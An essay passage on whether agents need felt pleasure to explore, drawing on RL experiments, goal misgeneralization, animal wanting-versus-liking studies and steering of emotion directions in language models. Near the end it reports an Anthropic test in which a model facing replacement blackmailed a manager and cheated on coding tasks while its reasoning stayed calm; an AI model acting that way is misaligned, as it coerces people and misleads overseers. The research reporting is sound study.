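In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested agents that start with no such advantage, training small neural networks from scratch in grid worlds of doors, keys and boxes. Some agents got only a reward for completing the task. Others also got a small bonus for novelty. A third group got a set of artificial drives that a computer search had selected from candidates, much as natural selection might. The search used two of the tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, and Metoyer kept a third, KeyCorridor, to test the result.

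The table gives the average success rate over all of training and, in brackets, how many of the 20 agents learned to solve the task reliably.

| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Task and novelty | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Task and searched drives | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Task and hand-designed drives | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

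The novelty bonus helped a lot where agents sometimes succeeded without it, but hardly at all on UnlockPickup, where they almost never did. The searched drives helped on every task, including the one the search hadn't used. On that task, Metoyer's hand-designed drives did better still. They rewarded the agent for picking up a key and opening the locked door, while the searched drives rewarded it for picking up any object and opening or shutting any door. These more specific rewards may not fully explain the better result, because the two sets also differed in whether the drive to open doors came back after an agent had satisfied it. Still, the result suggests that a designer who knows which steps matter can sometimes do better than a search that has to discover them.

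The drives found by search had a weakness similar to the one contraception exposes in human drives, in that an agent could get the reward without achieving the outcome it was meant to promote. Each drive has a level $h$ that starts at 0.5, and the agent gets reward by reducing $w h^2$, where $w$ is the drive's weight. The drive to pick things up has a weight of 0.632, so the first pickup in each attempt reduces its level to 0 and gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.25, or about 0.16. The level then stays at 0 until the next attempt. Reducing all four drives from their starting levels to 0 gives a total reward of 0.64.

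Metoyer then added a button that emptied every drive at once, and trained new agents with the same reward. The average success rate on DoorKey fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than that of agents with no drives. The agents' reward from the drives rose only from 0.592 to 0.637 per attempt, because they had already been collecting most of it without the button. Success probably fell because, once an agent has pressed the button, picking up the key and opening the door no longer earn any reward, so the drives stop leading it towards the solution.

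The search environments contained no button, so the search couldn't favour drives that would still work when one was available. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable shortcuts in those environments. Natural selection couldn't prepare us for contraception and cheap sugar in this way, because they arrived after it had shaped our drives. A designer can include shortcuts in advance, but only the ones they think of.

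Rewards for curiosity have failed in other ways. Metoyer mentions an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which a curious agent had a television whose channel it could change. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning, though it sometimes still learned the task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews several general-purpose motives and finds that each fails in its own way. For example, an agent rewarded for having many possible next situations may stay in a small area where it can easily switch between many of them.

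### Proxy rewards and enjoyment

Some limited agents need a reward for the means. They may need it even when their designer has stated the aim exactly, because they can't learn or plan well enough to find the means from the aim alone.

But an agent that needs such a reward doesn't necessarily need to enjoy anything. The reward in these experiments is a number that a program uses to update a table, adjust a network or compare plans. Someone could describe the agents' behaviour completely, including the time they spend opening empty boxes, without mentioning feelings.

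The rewards don't correspond to pleasure in an obvious way. The best reward for the boxes gives the agent −0.01 for opening one and −0.05 for most other things it does while hungry. We could equally say that it likes opening boxes or that it finds most other things worse. Adding 0.05 to every reward would change these numbers to 0.04 and 0, and Singh and colleagues note that adding a constant leaves the best behaviour the same. (It can change how an agent explores while it is still learning.) If the sign of a reward told us whether an agent was enjoying itself, adding 0.05 would make opening a box pleasant instead of unpleasant.

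Many agents can also do without the reward once they have learned from it. If an engineer removed the reward and stopped any further learning, an agent that had practised on empty boxes would keep opening them, because its table of estimates would still favour doing so. The agent in the corridors still needs the novelty bonus, because it uses it every time it plans. But that bonus is a number that grows with the time since the agent last tried something, and a counter can supply it.

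## How trained agents come to value useful behaviour for its own sake

Engineers choose an agent's reward, but not what it ends up valuing. An agent that earns reward by exploring might come to want to explore for its own sake, even if its designer cared only about the results. Critics of the argument about designed minds can therefore accept that nobody needs to build in a love of discovery, but reply that training may produce one anyway. People also seem to come to value things in a similar way within a single lifetime.

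### How people come to love the means

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill remarks that money in itself is no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and is useful only for what it buys. Yet many people want to have money more than they want to spend it, and their desire for more can keep growing even as they lose interest in what it buys. Mill explains this by association. Money has accompanied so many satisfactions that having it becomes a satisfaction too. He thinks the same happens with virtue. People first practise it because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and some come to love it for itself. Mill was glad of this because he thought life would otherwise offer few sources of happiness.

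Mill also held that people desire nothing except happiness, so he had to say that money becomes part of the miser's happiness. In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore attacked this as a plain contradiction. But Moore was attacking the claim that only pleasure is desirable, and Mill's observation about misers doesn't depend on it.

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, and he made this change central to a theory of personality. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. In another, a student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and stays with the subject for life. Similarly, a good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when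 careful work loses him money.

Allport thought people might acquire some supposed instincts, including curiosity, in this way. Evidence that babies explore almost from birth makes this unlikely for curiosity in general, but it could well be true of an interest in a particular subject, such as chemistry.

Allport's critics asked why the most practised skills aren't the strongest motives, if practised means turn into motives. Adults have been walking and dressing for decades, but few do either for its own sake. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. A child learning to dress does it for fun, and a new driver is eager to drive, but both lose the urge once the skill is automatic. Science and art still motivate people after years of practice because nobody finishes them.

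Most of Allport's evidence consists of stories like the sailor's, which allow other explanations. The sailor, now a banker, may miss his youth or his shipmates. Allport also cites experiments in which rats that learned a task when hungry often kept performing it after they had eaten their fill, and factory workers who had sped up to earn a bonus kept up the pace after it ended. But the rats and the workers may have continued only out of habit.

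### Telling a value from a habit

An agent values something intrinsically if it still wants it when it knows that it leads to nothing else the agent wants. One way to test this is to break the link between a behaviour and its outcome and see whether the behaviour continues. Psychologists have used a similar test, called outcome devaluation, on animals since the 1980s.

*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams. Animals first learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea, so the animals came to dislike the reward, and put them back with the lever. Pressing now brought nothing, so they couldn't learn anything new about its results. Animals with only a little training pressed less than before, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the reward. Animals with much more training kept pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off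 between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that later experiments repeated this result.

*Place vs. Response Learning* explains that when behaviour continues after its reward has been devalued, researchers class it as habit. They don't conclude that the overtrained animals had come to value pressing the lever for its own sake. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* defines a habit as something an animal does more or less automatically, without having the goal in mind. Mill also thought that people could go on doing from habit what they had stopped desiring.

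*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes an experiment in which rats kept working out of habit for food they no longer wanted. After the experimenters made the food unpleasant, the rats still pressed the lever as much as other rats did, but they went to the food tray less.

Behaviour can also survive devaluation because the animal has learned too little. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats with 16 training sessions pressed less once the food was bad and rats with 31 did not, as one would expect. But rats with only two or eight sessions, too few for a habit in the usual sense, didn't press less either. Offering a choice of levers distinguished these rats from those with 31 sessions, which reliably chose the lever they had trained on.

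So the test needs a second part. An agent that values something for its own sake should keep seeking it after learning that it leads to nothing else, and should also be flexible about how it gets it. It will find a new route if the old one is blocked, or give up something else it wants. The rats that crossed electrified grids to reach new places gave this kind of evidence about exploring, which a rat pressing a familiar lever in a familiar box does not.

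### Stored values

Many learning agents choose an action by looking up a stored number instead of working out each time what the action is for. The first time the robot that earns 2 for hot oatmeal finishes the oatmeal, its estimate for the situation just before the end goes up. The next time it reaches that situation, its estimate for the situation before that one goes up too. After enough breakfasts, its estimate for the open microwave door reaches 1.8. The robot then opens the door because 1.8 is higher than the number for leaving it shut, without considering the oatmeal.

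Now suppose the family stops wanting oatmeal, so finishing it earns nothing. A planner that knew this would immediately stop opening the door. The learning robot has to repeat the steps to find out. Suppose that on each attempt, every estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the sum of the reward that follows and 0.9 times the estimate for the next situation.

| Attempts since oatmeal became worthless | Value one step from the end | Value of the open door, two steps from the end |
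|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.32 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

After ten useless breakfasts, the open door has kept almost three quarters of its value, although the situation that follows it has lost about two thirds. This happens because the robot updates its estimate for the door from its estimate for the next situation, which is still too high. In a longer chain, the earliest steps would stay attractive even longer.

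For a while, the robot values an open door even though it no longer leads to anything useful. But the robot doesn't pass the full test, because this value falls as it learns that the link is gone, much as a click loses its appeal for an animal when food stops following it. If engineers switch off the robot's learning before the family changes its mind, the value never falls. But the robot also never finds out that the door has become useless, so it resembles a creature acting on an old belief more than one that values open doors for their own sake.

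### A goal and what always comes with it

A second possibility is that the agent learns to want the means from the start. Turner says in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led up to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may come to want the floor clear or the bin full, and it need never think about the reward.

If a cleaning robot's floor is clear whenever its bin is full, wanting either leads to the same behaviour and earns the same reward, so training does nothing to correct a robot that has learned to want the wrong one. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives a similar example, in which a cleaning robot could come to want dust in its vacuum cleaner. This works well while the only dust is on the floor, but the robot may one day find another source in the soil of a potted plant. *The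 Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) lists such correlations among the reasons a trained system might acquire goals its designers never intended.

Exploring, practising and gathering information seem likely candidates for behaviour that trained agents come to value for its own sake, because they help with many different tasks. An agent that liked finding things out would do well at almost any task its designers set, but so would an agent that found things out only when it needed to.

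Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what trained agents pursue when a goal is separated from something that usually accompanies it. In one video game, they trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated this experiment with the same result.

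Another of their games, called Keys and Chests, is closer to the question of means and ends. The agent moves through a maze of keys and locked chests. It gets a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key, but nothing for picking up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

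In the test, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the small pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show how many it is carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it got a reward. They plot the agent's average reward, which was much lower in the test, but they don't count the unnecessary keys it took.

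In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a new version of the game. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, but some had 10 keys and 3 chests, as in the test. With ordinary training, agents still collected too many keys unless the second kind made up at least about 10% of the training levels. In a simpler maze, where a mouse had to learn to go to a piece of cheese and not to the dish it usually lay on, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% made a large difference in the coin game.

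A short calculation shows why rare exceptions may not help. Suppose the best possible score on every level is 1, and that an agent with the wrong goal scores 0 on the levels that expose it and 1 on all the others. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the levels expose it, its average score is $1-\alpha$. Training never finds the very best agent, and usually stops at one whose average is within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best. So if

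$$\alpha\le\varepsilon$$

then an agent with the wrong goal is good enough to be the result. With exceptions in one level out of 100, it gives up only 0.01 per level.

Designers can do better by choosing the levels on purpose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested programs that find levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train it more on those. This usually helped. In Keys and Chests, it worked well when the program could calculate the best possible score exactly, but when it had to estimate that score from the agent's past successes, the most flexible of these programs did worse than ordinary training.

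A designer who wanted an agent to explore only when exploring was useful would need to train it in enough situations where exploring wasted time. Many designers would have no reason to do this, because they may not care whether an agent that does its job also likes to explore. This is one reason the word "directly" in premise 3 describes training so poorly.

It is less clear that the agent in the maze values keys for their own sake. It collects keys that lead to nothing, and a fixed habit of movement can't explain this, because every maze is new and the agent has to find a route to each key. But the researchers didn't let it learn during the test, so it couldn't discover that the extra keys were useless. An assumption that there will always be another chest would explain its behaviour almost as well as a liking for keys. The agent's attempts to reach the pictures of keys count slightly in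 favour of the liking, because those pictures have never helped it open anything.

It is also hard to say where in the agent such a liking would be. Langosco and colleagues' agents have one part that chooses actions and another, the value function, that estimates value. In the coin game, the estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. Its actions didn't match its value estimates, so we can't infer an agent's goals from its value function.

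### Preferences learned from people

Language models could also get such values from people. They first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, in which people enjoy puzzles, get bored and call proofs beautiful. A model that can accurately predict what a delighted mathematician will write next has presumably learned something about what delights mathematicians. That knowledge alone doesn't give it a preference for mathematics, since it can also predict the complaints of people who hate the subject.

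But developers then train the model to respond as one fairly consistent character. In 2024, Anthropic named curiosity among the traits it tried to give its Claude models. If a model produces this trait by drawing on what it has learned about curious people, it may also show other parts of human curiosity, such as a fondness for useless puzzles.

Learning from human judgements can also lead a program to confuse means with ends. Developers often ask people to choose between two examples of behaviour, then train a program to infer from the choices what people find rewarding. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that sees only her choice can't tell which, and the usual methods of learning rewards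 tend to treat whatever people choose as good in itself.

Marklund and colleagues show how badly this can go with an example that has three situations. We can picture them as ordinary life, a queue and a concert. A step of ordinary life is worth 0, a step in the queue −1 and the concert 20. After each concert, ordinary life goes on for a long time before there is another queue to join, say 100 steps on average. An agent that always joins the queue and goes on to the concert earns

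$$\frac{20-1}{102}\approx 0.19$$

per step, which is the best it can do.

Suppose a program infers from people's readiness to join the queue that each step in it is worth 1 instead of −1. Under this inferred reward, going to concerts earns an average of 21/102, or about 0.21, per step, whereas staying in the queue for ever earns 1. An agent trained on it will therefore stay in the queue and never reach a concert, much as Mill's miser holds on to money without using it for what it can buy. The agent's real average reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

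Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even slightly confusing means with ends has the same result, provided the end is valuable enough and available rarely enough. If people could go to a concert every few steps, the mistake would do much less harm. The researchers expect similar trouble in more realistic settings, but they haven't proved a general theorem.

### What language models choose

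In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models prefer. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and gave each outcome a score that fitted the choices. They also looked at short chains in which an earlier outcome makes a later one more or less likely. If a model values the earlier outcome only as a means, that outcome's score should follow from the scores of the later outcomes.

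Suppose a model scores a promotion at 10 and no promotion at 2, and assigns an employee who works hard a 60% chance of being promoted. If the model values hard work only as a means to promotion, it should score hard work at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. A higher score would suggest that the model also values hard work for its own sake.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' scores fitted this pattern better. This is weak evidence against the idea that capable models will value means for their own sake. But the models were only answering questions about imaginary outcomes. Human writing is full of sensible reasoning about means and ends, and a model could reproduce that reasoning without having values that affect its behaviour elsewhere.

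To test which tasks Claude Opus 4 prefers, Anthropic offered it pairs of tasks, along with the option of doing neither, and reported the results in the system card it published with the model in May 2025. The model tended to prefer tasks that would benefit people, and it usually preferred doing nothing to doing something harmful. It also had a weak preference for tasks that left it free to decide what to write.

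The preference for free choice is perhaps the closest of these results to play, but it was weak. The preference against harmful tasks has an obvious explanation, since developers train models to refuse them. A model also gives up nothing when it picks one task over another in such a test, and we can't tell from its choice whether it wants the task itself or the task's results.

A test closer to outcome devaluation would offer the model a puzzle whose answer everyone already knows, and set it against a dull job that somebody needs done. The tester could then make the puzzle harder to get at, or change the wording, and see whether the model still chose it. A model that kept choosing the puzzle would be in something like the position of the hungry rats that preferred exploring to food. Even then, it might be imitating people who love puzzles. (Researchers also look for representations of emotion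 inside language models, but these bear more on whether a model feels anything than on what it values.)

### Whether acquired values last, and whether they resemble ours

Defenders of the argument can reply that values picked up in training will fade when they stop being useful. The open door does lose its value for the robot, and agents trained on enough of the right levels stop collecting useless keys. But a value fades this way only if the agent keeps learning and its experience counts against the value.

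In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an agent's old goal when it gets a new one. They trained agents for 3 million steps to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them for another 3 million steps to reach a different object. Afterwards they put the agents in mazes with two objects, many of which the agents had never seen in training, and recorded which object each agent went to first.

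The agents' choices were orderly enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back. Agents trained on one goal and then another still favoured the first goal's colour and shape, even when the second goal had neither. The first goal also affected what they learned from the second. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring came to value red more and rings less than it would have otherwise.

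This shows that an old value can survive new training, but the new training did little to weaken it. In the runs behind this result, the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so the agents never reached the old one and went unrewarded. If they had, the old preference might have faded.

A liking for exploration would probably be hard to lose for a similar reason. Exploring often turns up something useful, so an agent with the liking would rarely do badly enough for training to weaken it. The value would be safest in an agent that stops learning when training ends. (A capable agent might also decide to get rid of the value, which is a different matter from losing it through experience.)

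Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may pick up such values, but they don't think the result would be much like human curiosity. In a footnote to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that an AI rewarded early in its training for exploring at random might develop instincts and desires about information. They expect these to be messy, as ours are, but in different ways.

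The experiments with mazes and coins partly support this view. What the agents came to pursue depended on accidents of their training, such as which side of the screen the coin was on. It would have been hard to predict that an agent trained to open chests would chase pictures of keys, and it is hard to call that behaviour play. An agent that acquired a drive to investigate might be just as odd. It might seek out anything it failed to predict and lose interest once it could predict it, whether or not it understood it.

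Their reply is weaker for agents that learn from people. The agents in the mazes had no exposure to human preferences, whereas a language model has been trained on countless descriptions of what people find interesting, dull or beautiful. If it acquires a taste for discovery, that taste could easily resemble ours. It might prefer a short proof to a long one, or a strange fact to a familiar one. We can't yet tell from tests of what models choose whether it would want these things as people do, or only choose them because people would.

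## Whether a motivating signal has to be felt as pleasure

An agent may want to explore for its own sake without enjoying it. Premise 4 holds that enjoyment is unnecessary if a designer can get the behaviour some other way. A critic could reply that feeling contributes something to motivation that no unfelt signal can, or that any signal able to motivate in the same way would be felt. Both replies depend on what "pleasure" means, and people use the word for at least four things.

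| Sense of "pleasure" | What it does | How a researcher can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward number | Changes what an agent learns | Read it from the program |
| Wanting | Makes an agent pursue something | See how hard the agent works for it |
| Liking | Registers how good something is when the agent gets it | Watch how the agent reacts to it |
| Felt pleasure | Is a conscious experience | Ask, if the agent can talk and we trust the answer |

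The simulated agents that practised on empty boxes had a reward number, and we have no reason to think they felt anything. In people, wanting, liking, felt pleasure and learning seem to occur together. Someone wants an apple and reaches for it, likes the taste, feels the pleasure, and is more likely to reach for an apple next time. But experiments on animals show that at least wanting and liking can occur separately.

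### Wanting and liking

In *Food reward*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems, and that researchers can change and measure them separately. They measure wanting by how much an animal eats or how hard it works for food. They measure liking by running a liquid into a rat's mouth through a small tube, so the rat doesn't have to want it enough to fetch it, and filming the rat's face. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste something bitter. Human babies and apes make similar faces.

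These faces depend on hunger as well as on sugar. Berridge found that rats reacted less positively to tastes when they were full and more positively after 48 hours without food, though 24 hours made no difference.

Dopamine is a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. Rats that lose nearly all of it in certain parts of the brain stop eating and will starve beside a full bowl unless someone feeds them. One theory is that they stop because food no longer gives them pleasure. *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) proposed using the rats' faces to test this theory. In a later experiment of this kind, Berridge's group destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in these areas, and the rats still reacted normally to sugar. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste that had made them ill. They seemed to still like food but no longer want it.

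Extra dopamine has the opposite effect. Mice with a mutation that raises their dopamine learned faster than ordinary mice to run to a sweet reward, but their faces showed no extra liking for it. In another experiment, rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and learned separately that a signal meant free sugar was coming. The researchers then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into a small area of the brain, and stopped delivering sugar. When the signal came on, the drugged rats pressed the lever much more than usual. They can't have been enjoying the taste more, because there was no sugar to taste, and in a separate test the drug didn't increase their liking reactions.

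So a brain can produce more pursuit without more liking. This supports premise 4, because pursuit is most of what an engineer would want from a drive to play or explore. The support is limited, though, because the drugged rats had eaten sugar and liked it before the test, and they may have learned to want it because they liked it.

Liking and felt pleasure are harder to separate, since a rat can't report what it feels. Winkielman, Berridge and a colleague tested people instead in 2005. They showed thirsty volunteers happy or angry faces too briefly for anyone to notice the expression, then offered them a drink. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more, although they reported no change in mood. Berridge thinks such results suggest that people can have a liking reaction they don't feel. But the volunteers may have had a slight feeling that they didn't report when asked about their mood.

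### Learning what a goal is worth

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine have proposed a possible function for feeling. They describe how one of them acquired a taste for watermelon on holiday in Sicily. One evening he ate some, drank too much red wine and was sick. The next day he went looking for watermelon as eagerly as before, and did not discover that it disgusted him until he put some in his mouth.

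Their rats behaved in the same way. In one experiment, rats that had pressed a lever for sugar water then became ill. When the researchers gave them the lever again, with no sugar water coming, they pressed as much as rats that had not associated the sugar with illness. Only those that had tasted the sugar water again in the meantime pressed less. (In the devaluation experiments with repeated illness, the animals got this second taste as part of the procedure.)

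Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food when they weren't hungry, then tested them hungry without delivering any food. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Dickinson and Balleine call learning a food's value in this way incentive learning.

Dickinson and Balleine propose that an animal has one system that reacts to food according to the state of its body, and another that plans actions. The planning system has no direct access to what the body needs. It learns a food's value when the animal eats the food and experiences the reaction, and Dickinson and Balleine suggest that the two systems interact through consciousness. A drug experiment supports the claim about how value is learned. They made two rewards unpleasant to rats by pairing both with illness, then let the rats taste one again under a drug that suppresses nausea and the other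 without the drug. The rats later worked more for the reward they had tasted under the drug, so the reaction during tasting seems to have set the reward's value.

This is the best evidence that feeling is useful, because it identifies a specific function for feeling and shows what goes wrong when an animal hasn't had the experience. But an unfelt signal from one system to the other would produce the same results. The drug suppresses the body's nausea response as well as the feeling of nausea, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them changed the value.

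An engineer could also connect the two systems directly. If a robot's planner can read the battery gauge, a low battery can immediately raise the value of the charger, even if the robot has never charged itself when nearly empty. Balleine's hungry rats would have done better with such a connection. A robot would still have to try things whose effects nobody had worked out in advance, such as a new fuel. It would then need to measure how the fuel had affected it, which it could do with a sensor.

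### A common scale for different needs

Animals also have to choose between things that have little in common, such as eating, keeping warm, resting and looking for a mate. The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued in 1992 that pleasure is the common currency in which animals compare them. In one of his experiments, rats had ordinary food in a warm nest and tastier food some distance away, in air at −15 °C. They went out into the cold for the tastier food, as though its pleasantness outweighed the discomfort.

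A common scale helps in comparing different needs. Suppose a delivery robot gains 40 points for delivering a parcel and loses 3 points for every degree its motor overheats. It should make a delivery that overheats the motor by 10 degrees, which loses 30 points, but not one that overheats it by 15, which loses 45. This comparison requires a single scale and a rule for converting each need into points, but it doesn't require the points to feel like anything.

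The human brain seems to use scales of value that have little to do with pleasure. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that researchers use measures of value to explain how people direct their attention and form habits, and that a cool-headed chess player can follow the changing value of a position without much pleasure or displeasure. He also warns against concluding that an agent has such a scale in its mind because its choices are consistent. If its choices are consistent enough, we can always describe it as maximising some number, even if it computes no such number when it chooses.

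Cabanac could reply that pain and pleasure do more than rank options. The pain of a burn interrupts whatever someone is doing and keeps their attention on the injury.

### Emotions as a by-product

Sloman and Croucher (1981) argue in *Why robots will have emotions* that a capable robot will have emotions even if its engineers don't design any. A robot in the real world will have many motives, and new ones will keep arising while it is busy. Its time and computing power are too limited to consider them all, but it can't ignore an emergency such as a fire, so urgent motives must be able to interrupt its other activities. Sloman and Croucher hold that emotions consist of complex processes in which the fulfilment or violation of a motive, real or imagined, disturbs the processes that other motives have started.

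In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) set out to design such an agent. In their later version, the agent is a nursemaid in charge of robot babies, which wander about, run out of charge and fall into ditches. A nursemaid carrying one baby to the charger has to notice when another is near a ditch and judge whether to change its plans. If alarms keep interrupting it after it has decided what to do, it will have trouble carrying out any plan, which is at least a little like anxiety.

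The argument threatens premise 4 because enjoyment could be impossible to leave out even if it were useless to the agent. But the argument is about disturbance, so it explains why a robot might be something like anxious or distracted better than why it would enjoy a game when nothing is urgent. It also leaves open whether the robot feels the disturbance. Sloman, who was still defending the argument in 1990, thought that an agent must also be able to monitor its own states to feel its emotions.

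Someone could combine these proposals and say that feeling arises when a single signal ranks the options, updates the agent's estimates of their value, interrupts the agent, and is available to its self-monitoring. On this view, an engineer who copied that arrangement would build a machine that feels, whether or not they meant to. They could try to use separate signals instead, with one number for comparing options, another for correcting predictions and an alarm for emergencies. Nobody knows whether a very capable agent could use separate signals without losing anything, and premise 4 seems most likely to fail on this point.

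### Designs without feeling

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, answered Sloman and Croucher in the 1990s in *Making Robots Conscious of Their Mental States*. He thought robots should be able to observe their own beliefs and reasoning, but their designers should not give them human-like emotions. In his view, human emotions work by changing which ideas come to mind. Anger, for example, brings up thoughts about its target and ways to attack it. He thought we inherited this chemical mechanism from simpler animals, for which it was a good design. A robot that has to respond to danger can instead treat the response as one of its goals and weigh it against the others.

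McCarthy accepted that an engineer could build something like panic by storing a level of fear as a number and letting it affect which sentences the robot retrieves from memory. But he thought this would take a special effort, because intelligence alone wouldn't produce it. He also wanted to stop a robot's subgoals from becoming independent of the goals they served, as they do in Mill's miser. He worried that if robots looked sad or bored, people would start to treat them as persons, and he thought human society was complicated enough already.

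In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that nobody needed to give the chess program Stockfish pleasure or pain, because neither is part of the theory of prediction and planning. They think evolution built pain in layers on top of a simple reflex. It first added a central signal meaning roughly "don't do that again", and later the ability to predict which actions would trigger the signal, so that even the thought of such an action feels bad.

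They contrast this with a mind that wants 200 strange things and adds them up into a score. When a plan scores worse than expected, this mind changes its predictions, which changes its later plans. It doesn't need to feel pain as well.

Stockfish is good evidence that a program can pursue a difficult aim extremely well without felt pleasure, since hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. But chess is an easy case, because the aim never changes, the program has no body to look after, and it never has to discover by experience what winning is worth. The mind with 200 wants is a better comparison, but nobody has built it. The history of pain matters less than it might seem, because even if pain developed through a series of accidents, it could now be doing something useful that would be hard to do another way.

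### Vulcans

The philosopher David Chalmers describes a more extreme case in *Reality+* (2022). His Vulcans, named after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*, are conscious beings who see colours, hear music and think about mathematics, but feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They still pursue aims such as advancing science or helping others. Chalmers uses them to argue about moral status, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one for a trivial convenience. If Vulcans are possible, then even a conscious agent could have aims without feeling pleasure.

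One could object that this description makes no sense, because a being that never felt good or bad about anything wouldn't care about anything either, and so would have no real aims. People who lose the capacity for pleasure in severe depression often lose interest in acting as well. But Berridge's rats show that pleasure and motivation can be lost separately. People also finish dull tasks because they promised to, with no obvious pleasure in the work or the result, though they may be avoiding guilt, which a Vulcan couldn't feel.

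A harder objection is that a Vulcan scientist needs some way to register that an experiment worked, so that she continues with that approach, and some way to register that it failed. If the state that registers success makes her persist and teaches her what to do next, perhaps it just is pleasure. We can use the word that way, but then the chess engine Stockfish also has pleasure whenever its score for a line of play goes up. If we mean felt pleasure, the Vulcan might not have it, because her state could be a thought, "that worked", which she is aware of but which doesn't feel good.

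The description therefore seems coherent, but such a creature may still be impossible to build. No known human is a Vulcan. People who feel no pain, for instance, still enjoy things. Premise 4 requires less than Chalmers's case, since an agent that does the useful work without being conscious at all would also satisfy it.

### Emotion-like representations in language models

A language model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a particular idea. They can then *steer* the model by adding more of that direction while it runs, and see what changes. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that directions for emotions were consistent across datasets and languages. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering towards an emotion changed the behaviour of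 all nine models tested, including the smallest, GPT-2. Steering is essential because being able to read an emotion from a model's activity doesn't show that changing the activity will change what the model writes, as *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and found a direction in the model's activations for each emotion. When a user reported taking Tylenol, the "afraid" direction became more active as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number in the message had changed.

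The directions also affected the model's stated preferences between tasks. The researchers asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed a description of an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after the first change and 15% of the time after the second.

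Steering changed more serious behaviour too. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a test in which an early version of the model acted as a company's email assistant. It learned that it was about to be replaced and that the manager responsible was having an affair, and it blackmailed him in 22% of cases. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Adding "desperate" also made the model cheat more on programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed.

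McCarthy expected human-like emotions to take special effort, but nobody deliberately put these directions into the model, which acquired them mainly by learning to predict human writing. This gives little support to Sloman and Croucher's view that emotions would come from having many motives and limited time, because the model could have learned about emotions from people who have them.

It is also unclear whose emotions the directions represent. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same directions for itself, the user and characters in stories. An actor needs some idea of a character's grief to play it, and that idea affects everything the actor does on stage even though the actor isn't bereaved.

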